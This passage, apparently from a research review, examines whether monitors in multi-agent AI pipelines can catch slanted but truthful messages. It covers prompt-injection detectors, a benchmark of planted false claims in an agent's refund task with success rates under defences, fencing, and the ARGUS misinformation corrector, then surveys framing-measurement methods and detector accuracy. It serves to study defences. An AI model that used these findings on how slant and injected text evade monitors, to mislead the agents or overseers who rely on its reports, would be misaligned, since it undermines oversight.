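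A detector can still catch a message it scores low if the operator sets a low enough threshold. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The detectors still missed 69%, 69% and 97% of a larger set of documents with planted instructions that changed the model's output, for example by making it translate or encode its answer. At the same threshold, ProtectAI's detector flagged 40% of the documents that contained no attack.

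The slanted supplier message has no harmful content and is entirely the kind of coherent business prose that made ProtectAI's detector miss the instructions. There is little reason to expect it to score higher.

Biswas also tried a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge. It missed 81% of the output-changing instructions at its preset threshold, but its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.42 to 0.63 for the three detectors. It generally scored the attacks higher than harmless documents, but nearly all its scores fell below the threshold. A general model might also detect slant better than these classifiers if someone prompts it to look for slant and sets the threshold using similar messages.

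### False claims about the task

The benchmark in *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing framing. In one case, an agent must settle a refund for a damaged item. The platform's record shows an authorised refund of $899.99, but the buyer has planted text in the evidence to get $1,074.99. In that text, the buyer can demand the higher sum outright or lead the agent to it with a false claim about the refund rules, the available options, the consequences of paying less, what the recorded figure means, or the amount authorised. Each of the benchmark's 90 cases keeps the harmful outcome the same while varying what the planted text is about.

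The table shows the attacks' average success rate across five models, with no defence and with two of the seven defences tested. The fence marks off text from tools as data. The removal filter uses a language model to strip out text that conflicts with the user's request.

| What the planted text is about | No defence | Fence | Removal filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's objective | 15.0% | 12.7% | 2.4% |
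| Decision rules | 21.2% | 19.0% | 5.4% |
| Available actions | 19.0% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Consequences | 13.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% |
| The meaning of an observation | 12.4% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| The current state of the world | 18.6% | 18.9% | 12.1% |

The removal filter worked well against text about the objective and against false claims about rules, actions and consequences. It did much worse with the last two rows, where the planted text is about observations and the state of the world and reads like ordinary task data. In the two models examined in detail, it completely removed 78% to 85% of the text about the objective, but only 26% to 34% of the text in those two rows.

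The agents' own warnings followed a similar pattern. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted planted text about its objective, it called the text manipulative in 69% of cases, and GLM-5 did so in 38%. For both models, the rate was lowest for text about either observations or the state of the world.

A slanted message also reads like ordinary task data, so the result suggests that filters may miss it too. But the planted claims were false, and the agent could always disprove them by consulting a record or procedure. That probably helps explain why only about one attack in six succeeded even without a defence. A purchasing agent that has only the analyst's summary can't do the same check.

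Zhang, Bertran and colleagues define an injection as text that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to determine, regardless of its wording. They class a false claim about something within the source's authority as misinformation. The analyst's job is to report on suppliers, and its slanted message contains no false claim, so the message is neither an injection nor misinformation under these definitions.

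### Fences and fact checks

Fencing is a common precaution for text from other agents. The program that runs the agent wraps the text in markers to label it as data, not instructions. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, includes fencing among the design rules drawn from building one such program, but warns that fenced text can still influence the model. In the task-tampering benchmark, fencing lowered the attacks' overall success rate only from 17.0% to 15.6%, and it didn't help at all against false claims about the state of the world.

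This is expected. A fence can stop the purchasing agent from obeying the analyst's message, but the agent is supposed to use the message as information, and framing changes that information. If the message says "multi-year" where the file says 36 months, the agent will reason from the vaguer term whether or not markers surround the message.

Defences against misinformation do examine content. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARGUS, which places a corrective agent on the busiest or most suspicious channels between agents. This agent reads each message sentence by sentence, checks doubtful statements against information stored in its own language model, and rewrites those that conflict with it. In tests on 108 tasks with planted falsehoods, ARGUS raised the share of tasks completed successfully by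 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model.

ARGUS defines misinformation as content that contradicts the factual knowledge stored in a language model. No model has stored knowledge of how many outages a particular supplier had last quarter, so ARGUS would struggle to detect even a false claim about them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that information that changes over time or comes from outside sources will need other defences. The slanted message is even harder to catch. The corrective agent also looks for ambiguous phrasing, so it might notice "some service interruptions", but it would have no reason to correct the phrase because nothing in the model's stored knowledge contradicts it.

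### A direct test

No published study appears to have tested an injection filter on slanted messages that contain only true facts and no instructions. The paired test used emails that asserted authority, and the other experiments used planted instructions or false claims.

One result suggests that a filter could detect more framed messages if it had a policy describing them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, planted misleading viewpoints in models and backed them with invented evidence. A safety classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, detected 81% of these attacks when it had a policy written to detect them. But the attacks also included an instruction to use the planted viewpoint, which the classifier could detect. The detection rate also doesn't measure how many harmless messages the classifier would flag under that policy.

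The recall experiment in Taiwan used genuine public comments, which moved the first agent's stance by 0.171 on a scale from -1 to +1. Hsu and colleagues found that the agent's written reasons also became more negative in tone in 28 of 32 cases. Injection filters don't measure tone, and Hsu and colleagues didn't test any filter on the comments or the reasons. They also caution that the change in tone is not a validated detector.

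A direct test would be easy to run because the experiment by Giannouris and colleagues already pairs neutral and promotional summaries of the same facts. A researcher could score both with each filter and calculate the AUROC. A result near 0.5 would confirm that the filters can't detect slant. The first Prompt Guard might do somewhat better, because Meta's sample injection for it is a request to recommend a product, and the classifier may have learned to flag sales language. But then it would probably also flag an enthusiastic summary that described the drawbacks fairly.

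## How do communication researchers identify frames, slant and agendas?

Communication researchers look for patterns across many articles. They can't rely on the cues that injection filters use, because news articles rarely give readers instructions and most of their content is true. Some researchers sort articles with a written codebook, some count the phrases that each political party favours, and some compare how much attention different topics get. They designed these methods for hundreds or thousands of articles, but a message between agents may be three sentences long.

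### Coding with a codebook

A codebook is a written set of categories with definitions and examples. Researchers draft the categories, train two or more people to apply them, measure how often they agree, and revise the definitions until agreement is good enough.

Kunjar and colleagues followed this procedure with American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of them read a random sample of 100 from 2,224 relevant articles, looking for recurring ways of presenting the outbreak. Over several rounds of reading and discussion, they settled on seven frames and described each by the problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy it promoted. They then labelled 100 articles for whether each frame appeared at least once. After two rounds, they agreed on 95% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.84.

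Part of that agreement came from a rule that coders should count only explicit frames and ignore connotations. The rule makes sense for newspapers, but "some service interruptions" in the slanted supplier message works entirely through connotation. A monitor that followed the same rule would gain consistency by ignoring some of the framing it was meant to detect.

Frames like these are issue-specific and fit little besides mpox, whereas generic frames fit many issues. The best-known generic set comes from *Framing European Politics* (Semetko and Valkenburg, 2000), a study of Dutch newspapers and television around a European summit in 1997. Semetko and Valkenburg took five frames from earlier research and wrote 20 yes-or-no questions to detect them. A story's score for a frame is the average of the answers to that frame's questions, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present).

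| Frame | One of the questions, in brief | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution of responsibility | Is some level of government responsible for the problem? | 0.50 |
| Conflict | Do parties, groups or countries disagree? | 0.39 |
| Economic consequences | Does the story mention financial gains or losses? | 0.18 |
| Human interest | Does the story put a human face on the issue? | 0.17 |
| Morality | Does the story contain a moral message? | 0.02 |

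Semetko and Valkenburg also tested whether their 20 questions fell into the five intended groups. They used factor analysis, which finds questions whose answers rise and fall together. Eighteen questions fell into the intended groups, and they dropped the other two, one about winners and losers and one about the need for urgent action.

Four coders agreed on 92% to 100% of answers, depending on the question. These raw percentages overstate reliability for rare frames such as morality, because coders can agree by answering "no" every time.

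Both supplier messages report that the supplier is 12% cheaper, so both would arguably get a "yes" on all three economic questions and a score of 1. A coder using the codebook would correctly find an economic frame in each, but the scores would not show that one message was slanted.

The Media Frames Corpus, a widely used collection of annotated American news, uses a longer generic list of 15 categories: economic; capacity and resources; morality; fairness and equality; legality, constitutionality and jurisprudence; policy prescription and evaluation; crime and punishment; security and defence; health and safety; quality of life; cultural identity; public opinion; political; external regulation and reputation; and other. Boydstun and colleagues drew up the list in 2014 for American debates about immigration, tobacco and same-sex marriage.

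*Generalizability of Media Frames* (Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues, 2025) tested these categories on 300 Brazilian news articles. Two annotators labeled the articles in four rounds and discussed their disagreements after each. Their final agreement on the main frame was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Agreement in the original corpus never exceeded 0.70.

Daffara and colleagues don't conclude from their higher agreement that the categories suit Brazil better than America, because the original project kept bringing in new annotators while theirs had the same two people talking every week. The two annotators also tended to fall back on broad categories when an article fitted nothing else well, and they never used "cultural identity". High agreement can mean that two coders have learned each other's habits, and a third person with the same codebook might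 disagree with both.

Broad categories can also combine opposing frames, as Daffara and colleagues illustrate with earlier research on migration news. The "cultural identity" category was only slightly more common in liberal texts. When the researchers split it into immigrants as a source of diversity and immigrants as a threat to national cohesion, the new categories clearly separated liberal from conservative texts. A supplier codebook would need similar splits, with categories such as "presents the saving as outweighing the outages", and someone would have to write them for each kind of decision.

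### Clustering the parts of a frame

Matthes and Kohring (2008) complained in *The Content Analysis of Media Frames* that framing researchers often fail to explain where their frames come from. One study's only explanation was that a frame "emerged from the analysis". Researchers who work this way may find frames that exist mainly in their own view of the issue. Coders who have learned a list of frames also tend to force new articles into one of them.

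Computer analysis didn't solve the problem of identifying frames. One program grouped words that tended to occur together in press releases and news about Republican presidential candidates in 1996. It produced 28 "frames", including one made up of the words charity, charities, charitable and money, which critics pointed out was a topic rather than a frame.

Matthes and Kohring's alternative is to code the parts of a frame separately and let a statistical procedure find which parts occur together. They tried it on 1,000 *New York Times* articles about biotechnology, 100 for each year from 1992 to 2001. The variables covered each element of Entman's definition:

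- for the problem, the article's topic and main actor
- for the cause, who was responsible for benefits and for risks
- for the moral judgement, which benefits and risks the article mentioned
- for the remedy, whether it judged biotechnology positively or negatively.

The last of these is a stand-in, because the data came from an earlier project that hadn't recorded recommendations. Matthes and Kohring instead assumed that a negative judgement implied a call to stop.

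Next, Matthes and Kohring turned every category into a yes-or-no variable and kept those that applied to more than 5% of articles. They grouped the articles using Ward's method, which starts with each article as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds the least variation within groups. Because this would eventually put every article in a single group, the researcher must decide where to stop. Researchers usually stop just before an "elbow", a merger that adds much more variation than the previous one. For 1992 to 1996, going from four groups to three added 105 to the measure of variation and going from three to two added 210, so they stopped at three.

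The elbow for 1997 to 2001 was much fainter. Going from seven groups to six added 40, going from six to five added 69, and going from five to four added 72. The researchers stopped at six after checking that other solutions were no easier to interpret. The number of frames still depended partly on their judgement, though they published the figures behind it.

Coders using this method never see the frames, so they can't force articles into them, and new frames can appear. In the second period, for example, articles on genetically modified food formed a new group, the only negative one in the ten years. Single elements are also easier to code than whole frames, but some remain hard, including the evaluations that a monitor for slant would depend on heavily. In a small check across 12 countries, coders' reliability was 0.70 for positive evaluations and 0.68 for negative ones, compared with 0.82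 for the types of benefit and risk.

The groups can also hide whether an article is one-sided. The largest group in the first period, "Economic Prospect", held 38% of the articles. Matthes and Kohring describe it as a frame in which risks are not discussed at all, but their figures show that 31% of its articles held business responsible for risks and 37% contained a negative judgement. Articles that weighed both sides were therefore given the same label as articles that were only positive. If a monitor sorted supplier messages into groups like this, the neutral and the slanted message might well end up in the same group.

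### Measuring slant from two sides' phrases

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, measured whether a newspaper's language was closer to that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. Their method needs two sides known in advance, but it identifies the loaded phrases from those sides' own speech, so no one has to list them.

In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, for the same tax. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro counted the two- and three-word phrases in that year's Congressional Record, after removing very common words. They discarded phrases that were too rare or too common in newspapers, which removed procedural phrases.

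They then ranked the remaining phrases by a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the parties' usage departs from what equal usage would produce. A simple ratio would have favoured phrases that one party used once and the other never used, which can easily happen by chance. They kept the top 500 phrases of each length.

The next step converts phrases into a score. For each phrase, Gentzkow and Shapiro fitted a line relating its share of a politician's phrase use to that politician's ideology, measured by George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the politician's constituency. The line has an intercept a and a slope b, which is positive for phrases that Republicans favour. If f is the phrase's share in a newspaper, the newspaper's slant is:

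slant = Σ bₚ(fₚ − aₚ) / Σ bₚ²

The sum is over all phrases p. The formula finds the ideology that best explains the newspaper's mix of phrases, as if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

An operator might apply this to suppliers by collecting reports from analysts and scoring those who argued for signing contracts as 1 and those who argued against as 0. Suppose that only two phrases distinguish the groups, "service interruptions" and "service outages". When supporters use one of the two, they choose "service interruptions" 80% of the time and "service outages" 20% of the time. For opponents, the percentages are reversed. "Service interruptions" then has an intercept of 0.2 and a slope of 0.6, and "service outages" has an intercept of 0.8 and a slope of −0.6.

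A message that uses "service interruptions" once, and never "service outages", scores (0.48 + 0.48) / 0.72 = 1.33, which is more favourable than the average supporter. Replacing the phrase with "service outages" lowers the score to −0.33, which is more hostile than the average opponent. Changing one word moves the score from beyond one end of the scale to beyond the other because the message contains nothing else to average it against.

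Newspapers contain enough text to avoid this problem. The 433 newspapers in the study used the 1,000 phrases more than 13,000 times each in a year on average, and even the smallest quarter averaged over 4,000 uses. The scores were still noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied their formula to members of Congress, the results had a correlation of 0.61 with an existing measure of the members' ideology. From this they estimate that about 63% of the variation in slant between newspapers is probably noise. The newspapers' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with readers' own ratings.

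They also left out the *Chicago Defender*, a newspaper with a mainly Black readership, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the mean. Much of that score came from the phrase "African American", which strongly predicts liberal ideology in Congress but is ordinary vocabulary in the *Defender*. Similarly, an agent that monitors reliability would often use the word "outages" in its reports, and a slant score trained on sales arguments could wrongly count that as a sign of slant.

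Short texts also cause problems at the training stage. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2016) showed that when the number of possible phrases is large compared with the amount of speech, many phrases will be used mostly by one side by chance. A naive measure counts these chance differences as partisanship, and the resulting error can be orders of magnitude larger than the real difference. A good check is to rerun the measure with party labels assigned at random, since any consistent difference it still finds between the two vocabularies is noise.

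After correcting the error, Gentzkow and colleagues estimated how often an observer could correctly guess a speaker's party from one minute of speech. Their estimates were 54% for the Congress of 1873 to 1875 and 73% for that of 2007 to 2009, when consultants were coaching both parties on what to say. The slanted supplier message takes less than 20 seconds to read aloud, and nobody has coached analyst agents to use one side's wording or the other's.

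### Comparing rankings of topics

Agenda-setting research compares how the news media and the public rank issues. During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most (*The agenda-setting function of mass media*, 1972). The voters' priorities closely matched the emphasis that news media gave to each issue. McCombs and Shaw proposed that readers learn how important an issue is from how much information a story contains and where the story is placed.

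The match alone can't show that the news caused the voters' concerns. Editors might have been following the public, or both might have been following the candidates. Later researchers ran experiments to separate these possibilities.

A monitor could apply the comparison of rankings to a message and the evidence behind it. Suppose the analyst's file covers five topics, and the operator ranks them by how much space each gets, first in the file and then in the message.

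| Topic | Rank in the evidence | Rank in the message | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Security | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Cost | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Contract | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Support | 5 | 2 | 9 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns the squared differences into a score between −1, for exactly opposite rankings, and 1, for identical ones. The differences add up to 26, and n is the number of topics:

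ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 26) / (5 × 24) = −0.3

The message doesn't follow the priorities in the file. If anything, it leans the other way, with cost and support moved up and reliability and security moved down.

But −0.3 is weak evidence of anything deliberate. Five topics have 120 possible orders, and 41 of them give a correlation of −0.3 or lower, so an analyst that arranged the topics at random would do this about a third of the time. Small changes in wording could also change the score. If reliability and support swapped ranks in the message, ρ would rise to 0.1, and in a short message a few extra words about the outages could swap them. Many short messages would give each topic one clause of similar length, leaving little to rank the topics by except their order.

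The same score would mean more if it recurred in report after report.

### Is emphasis framing one thing?

The five topics in the table are attributes of a single supplier, whereas McCombs and Shaw studied separate public issues. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how agenda-setting research spread from issues to the attributes of issues and candidates, and acknowledge that this moved it closer to framing. Given the same numbers, one researcher could therefore call the supplier message agenda-setting and another could call it emphasis framing.

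Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, think this sort of overlap has made the concept nearly useless. They want researchers to stop using "framing" as a general label, separate equivalence framing from emphasis framing, and return to the narrower idea of presenting the same information in different ways.

Their first argument is that experiments are open to Scheufele and Tewksbury's objection that emphasis framing includes most of persuasion. If one group reads about a policy's cost and another about its fairness, any difference in their opinions might show only that one argument was better.

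Cacciatore and colleagues also argue that agenda-setting and framing work through different mental processes. Agenda-setting depends on accessibility, meaning that repeated or prominent coverage makes a topic easier to recall. This should happen to some degree in almost everyone who sees the coverage. Framing, in their account, depends on applicability. A presentation calls up a schema, a mental pattern the reader already has and uses to interpret the information. A reader without the matching schema should be unaffected. A definition based on salience, such as Entman's, merges the two mechanisms and makes framing look more common and powerful than it is.

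They also criticize studies that use clustering to mine texts for frames with little thought about how the resulting categories would affect an audience. They don't name Matthes and Kohring, but the criticism applies to them fairly well, because their biotechnology study doesn't show that the "Economic Prospect" articles made anyone keener on biotechnology.

According to Brugman's summary of their reply, Brüggemann and D'Angelo agree with Kunjar and colleagues that studies of emphasis reflect real communication better. Leeper and Slothuus conclude that researchers should study both kinds of framing and always state which one they mean.

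Equivalence framing includes the contrast between "saved" and "lost". Brugman also includes changes of unit, such as a rate per day instead of per year. "3 outages last quarter" and "an average of one outage a month" are equivalent in this sense, and so are "a 36-month lock-in" and "a three-year contract".

For a monitor, Cacciatore and colleagues are right that equivalence and emphasis need separate measures, even if they are wrong to reserve the word "framing" for equivalence. A check for equivalence framing can compare possible wordings of one fact, but a check for emphasis requires knowing which other facts the sender could have included. A single "framing score" would combine the two, and a reviewer who received an alert wouldn't know whether to look for a loaded word or a missing topic.

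The argument about mechanisms is harder to apply to language models, because accessibility and applicability are theories of human memory and models may not work that way. The theory still suggests a testable hypothesis, that the same message may influence one agent but not another, depending on what each already favours. In the experiment by Seckin and colleagues, persuasion worked better on beliefs that the target already valued, which fits this hypothesis, though the experiment involved open argument.

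### Moving the methods into a pipeline

Each method requires an outlet that produces the text, an issue the text is about, and something to compare the text with. A pipeline of AI agents has rough equivalents of these.

| Method | In place of the outlet | In place of the issue | In place of the reference corpus | Text in the original research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook | The sending agent | A recurring decision, such as choosing a supplier | Messages about that decision that people have coded | 100 articles to define seven mpox frames |
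| Clustered elements | A set of sending agents | The same recurring decision | The other messages in the set | 1,000 articles |
| Two sides' phrases | One agent's messages over a long period | Any decision with two recognisable sides | Reports written to argue for each side | Over 13,000 phrase uses per newspaper, on average |
| Ranked topics | The sending agent | The topics within one decision | A ranking from the evidence or from the recipient's task | News coverage of a presidential campaign |

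The idea of an outlet doesn't transfer easily to AI agents. The *New York Times* is recognisably the same newspaper from one year to the next, but an analyst agent is a model with a set of instructions and tools, and its operator can change any of these overnight. A slant score for the old version may not apply to the new one. Some agents exist only for a single task and never build up a record.

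The amount of text needed is just as big a problem. If each supplier report contained three of the listed phrases, an analyst would have to write more than 1,300 reports to match a small newspaper's 4,000 uses. An agent that handles hundreds of purchases a week might produce that many, but the result would describe the agent's habits and come too late to stop the one report that mattered. The codebook is the exception, because it needs a lot of text only while people are writing and testing it. After that, a coder can apply it to a single message. Language models can now do some of the coding, but their accuracy varies widely between tasks.

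An operator can rerun an agent pipeline with a different slant, which researchers cannot do with a newspaper's past coverage. To build both sides of a reference corpus in an afternoon, the operator can give an analyst agent the same file a thousand times, telling it to support the contract in half of the runs and oppose it in the other half. The operator can then use the random-label check from the congressional research to test whether the two sets of reports really differ. However, an agent told to promote a position may write differently from one that leans the same way out of habit, so a phrase list learned from the first might miss the second.

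### Slanted compared with what?

The hardest problem is finding a reference point for measuring bias. Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025), who present a tool for tracking major American news publishers in *Media Bias Detector*, point out that statistical bias is a departure from a true value, and that for news there generally isn't one. People feel they can see bias in a single article because they treat their own opinion as the truth. Wang and colleagues therefore compare publishers with each other, or with themselves over time. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise state that their index can't compare a newspaper with "unbiased" reporting.

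A relative measure shows how favourable a source is compared with others, but not whether it is too kind or too harsh. Hoxha and Qirici (2026), in *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, scored 124 Albanian news sources on each topic by subtracting the share of negative articles from the share of positive ones. The overall average was −0.192, so a source that scored −0.1 would have counted as more favourable than average despite having more negative articles than positive ones. Similarly, a monitor that compared a company's analysts with each other would find nothing wrong if they all played down outages.

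The supplier rankings show how much the result depends on the standard chosen. The message's ranking of topics had a correlation of −0.3 with the evidence file. But if the purchasing agent's instructions list its priorities as cost, support, reliability, contract and security, the same order as in the message, the correlation with the instructions is 1. The analyst buried the outages if the evidence file is the standard, but answered the buyer's question if the instructions are.

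The file isn't a neutral standard either. Reliability may take up the most space in it only because every outage generates pages of logs, while the lock-in clause takes up one line. An operator could instead rank the topics by their importance to the decision, but would then have to judge how much an outage matters compared with a discount, and software buyers disagree about this.

Short technical messages make the problem worse because they leave little room for balance. Suppose a coding agent runs 200 tests and 2 fail. It could report that 198 tests passed, that 2 tests failed, or that 99% passed. All three are true, and none is obviously the neutral version. Giving both numbers helps, but one still has to come first, and for a reader about to release the program, which tests failed matters more than how many. If the 2 failures are in the payment code, the most useful message opens with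 them and barely mentions the other 198 tests, even though it is one-sided by any word count.

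## How accurate are automated frame and slant detectors?

Automated detectors find some frames about as reliably as trained people do, and others not much better than chance. They are most accurate when the text states the frame or slant explicitly and least accurate when a reader has to infer it. Nearly all the evidence comes from news. The few tests on AI-written text show a similar pattern, but they used articles and social media posts, not reports written by one agent for another.

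### Stated and implied frames

In the mpox study by Kunjar and colleagues, two language models and two human coders looked for the seven frames in the same 100 articles. The models had written instructions but no labelled examples. The coders worked in two rounds and could discuss their disagreements in between. In the table, the human columns give the kappa between the two coders, and the model columns give the kappa between each model and the first coder's final labels.

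| Frame | Share of articles | Coders, first round | Coders, second round | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial disparities and the name "monkeypox" | 12% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Human-interest stories | 9% | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Public health failure | 19% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Global relations | 10% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Broader health issues | 21% | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
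| Sexual stigma and transmission | 38% | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Preparedness and surveillance | 31% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Claude averaged 0.63, slightly above the coders' first-round average of 0.57 and well below their second-round average of 0.84. The first round is arguably the fairer comparison, because neither model could discuss the hard cases with a colleague. Kunjar and colleagues tried human feedback and extra training as a substitute for such discussion, but these didn't produce the same improvement.

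The models did well on frames that articles express openly, such as whether "monkeypox" is a racist name. The preparedness frame is harder to recognise because it covers both calls for aggressive action and resistance to it. The coders also struggled with this frame at first.

The frame about sexual stigma and transmission is an exception. The coders agreed on it fairly well from the start, but Claude scored only 0.47, while a simple word-counting classifier trained on 400 labelled articles scored 0.55. Articles about mpox often mention how it spreads, so the hard part is probably judging how much discussion is enough for the frame to apply, and examples may teach that better than a definition.

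The test is small. Only nine articles contained the human-interest frame, so a single mistake on that frame changes kappa by about 0.07.

News articles are also much longer than most messages between agents. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (Mahmoud, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) studies how writers use time to persuade, and it works with single sentences, which are closer to what a monitor would read. Writing that inflation rose by 2% in 2024 only reports a fact, but writing that it has been rising for years because policy has failed makes an argument. In the supplier case, "3 outages last quarter" is a report, while "now 3 outages in a single quarter" uses the same fact to suggest that things are getting worse.

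Annotators labelled more than 20,000 sentences from English and German news for eight such frames, including urgency, nostalgia and contrasts between then and now. GPT-5.2, working from instructions alone, found 67% of the sentences that contained any of these frames. Only 34% of the sentences it flagged had a frame, according to the annotators, which gives an F1 of 0.45. That is about three times the precision of random flagging, since roughly 11% of all the sentences contained a frame.

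The models found urgency and then-and-now contrasts more consistently than most other frames. Both are fairly common and tend to come with recognisable words. Nostalgia has weaker verbal cues and is also rare, so the study can't show whether the weak cues or the rarity makes it hard to detect.

### Trained detectors on new topics

Training on labelled examples improved accuracy more than using a larger model did. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on part of their corpus and raised its F1 from 0.33 to 0.57. It missed more framed sentences than GPT-5.2 but raised far fewer false alarms, with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.54. XLM-R, with only 270 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.51 after training, while the 32-billion and 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 both scored 0.44 without that training.

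GPT-5.2 is the newest model in any of these tests, and nobody seems to have published results on news frames for GPT-6 or the Claude 5 models. Newer models may well apply a codebook more carefully. But within the Qwen3 family, increasing size alone had stopped improving results, which suggests that part of the problem is matching these particular annotators' judgments on borderline cases.

A detector trained on one set of topics can do much worse on another. Daffara and colleagues trained XLM-RoBERTa to pick an article's main frame from the 15 categories of the Media Frames Corpus. They also gave GPT-4o the annotation guidelines but did not train it. The table shows how often each model picked the right frame.

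| Detector | American news | Brazilian news |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on American news | 67% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, no training | 46% | 59% |
| Always choosing the most common frame | 21% | 23% |

The trained classifier's performance probably fell more than the table suggests, because the scoring was more generous for Brazilian articles, where an answer counted as right if it matched either of two annotators. The looser scoring may also explain part of GPT-4o's rise. The language, country and topics all changed together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the classifier's fall.

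*Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron, 2025), which used the same classifier, reports that it was particularly weak on abstract or rare frames in the Brazilian articles, such as morality, fairness and quality of life.

A company that trained a detector on supplier reports could run into the same problem when its agents started writing about insurance or job applicants. It could label new examples for each kind of decision, or use a general model that starts out less accurate but depends less on the topic. Either way, accuracy on supplier reports would be a poor guide to accuracy on job applicants.

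### Propaganda and party slant

*Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could find six propaganda techniques in news articles. GPT-4's average F1 was only 0.16, compared with 0.67 for a specially trained system. With the same prompting method, it scored 0.31 on name-calling and 0.09 on exaggeration or minimisation, the technique that "some service interruptions" most resembles. These scores are low even though propaganda techniques look easier to detect than frames, because many, such as name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear, are overt.

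These scores are low partly because the benchmark requires a detector to mark the exact phrases that contain a technique. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) trained a detector on the same articles, and its F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.82 when it only had to decide whether a sentence contained a technique. Sentence-level detection is good enough for a monitor, because a reviewer who receives an alert can find the phrase within the sentence.

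Newer general models do better, but they differ in how readily they flag text. In *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026), GPT-4.1 had 71% recall and 54% precision, while a Claude Opus model had 41% recall and 64% precision. Replacing one with the other could sharply change the number of flags even if the messages stayed the same.

Research on party slant in American television had a more favourable result. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to score news segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). The scores agreed closely with those of trained human raters. The main findings also held when four other models with different political leanings scored a random sample of the segments.

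The task was easier than judging a supplier report. Everyone involved knew what the two ends of the scale meant, and the programmes were far apart on it, which makes high agreement easier to get. *Hannity*, on Fox News, averaged about 85, while the three broadcast networks stayed close to 50.

Eight surface features, including blame for each party, negative sentiment towards it and inflammatory language, also explained 73% of the variation in the partisanship scores. The slanted supplier message contains no blame or inflammatory language.

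Still, this evidence is encouraging for monitoring. Many decisions in a pipeline also have two clear ends, such as signing or rejecting a contract. A general model could probably place a report between them more reliably than it could pick one of 15 abstract frames. The score would measure how far the report favours signing, but the facts may justify that position.

### Articles and posts by AI systems

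To test detection on AI-written text, Jose and colleagues extracted theses from 1,000 news articles and had three models write about them. They told the models to write propaganda in some cases and to avoid it in others. They then ran the models' texts through a classifier trained on 844 articles from propaganda and mainstream sources.

| Writer | Flagged when asked for propaganda | Flagged when asked for non-propaganda |
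|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |

The columns sort articles by what the writer was told to do, and a model can fail to follow its instructions. The first column can therefore differ from the classifier's recall, and the second from its false-positive rate. Three experts read 200 of Llama's articles and mostly agreed with the classifier, with kappas of 0.86 to 0.97. So many of the articles that Llama was told to write as propaganda, but that the classifier did not flag, probably weren't propaganda.

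The same applies to the supposed false alarms. More than half of the theses came from propaganda articles, and a model that tries to write neutrally about one may still repeat some of its slant. The neutral Llama articles that the classifier flagged contained slightly more propaganda techniques on average than the ones it passed (2.6 versus 2.2). For Mistral, there was no significant difference. None of these articles was an ordinary business message, so the figures don't show how often the classifier would flag one.

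The prompt explicitly asked for propaganda-style messaging, and the models produced lines about national survival and catastrophe. A classifier that detects these lines has learned to recognise framing much more overt than a phrase like "the contract is multi-year".

Its companion, which looks for individual techniques, made mistakes that would matter more in business prose. It labeled "languishing" as loaded language in a report on raw sugar prices, and a prayer for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving. It also tended to flag insults that an article had only quoted. When looking for casting doubt, it mainly flagged questions, and it agreed with people so poorly that Jose and colleagues left that technique out of their analysis. In each case the detector reacted to a word or form that often accompanies the technique.

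Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied posts that agents apparently wrote for each other on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, although they couldn't verify that every account belonged to an agent. They looked for posts that turn an event, such as a court ruling, into a claim about AI agents as a group. A post counted as a strong claim if it identified with AI agents as a group and met at least two of three other criteria. Qwen3.5-397B coded 1,706 posts, and a Claude Sonnet model independently recoded a sample. The table gives their agreement on the 97 posts that both coded.

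| What the coders looked for | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies with AI agents as a group | 86% | 0.72 |
| Says that agents share circumstances | 85% | 0.70 |
| Contrasts agents with others, such as AI companies | 76% | 0.52 |
| Says what agents are owed or threatened by | 72% | 0.41 |
| Strong claim, combining the above | 68% | 0.37 |

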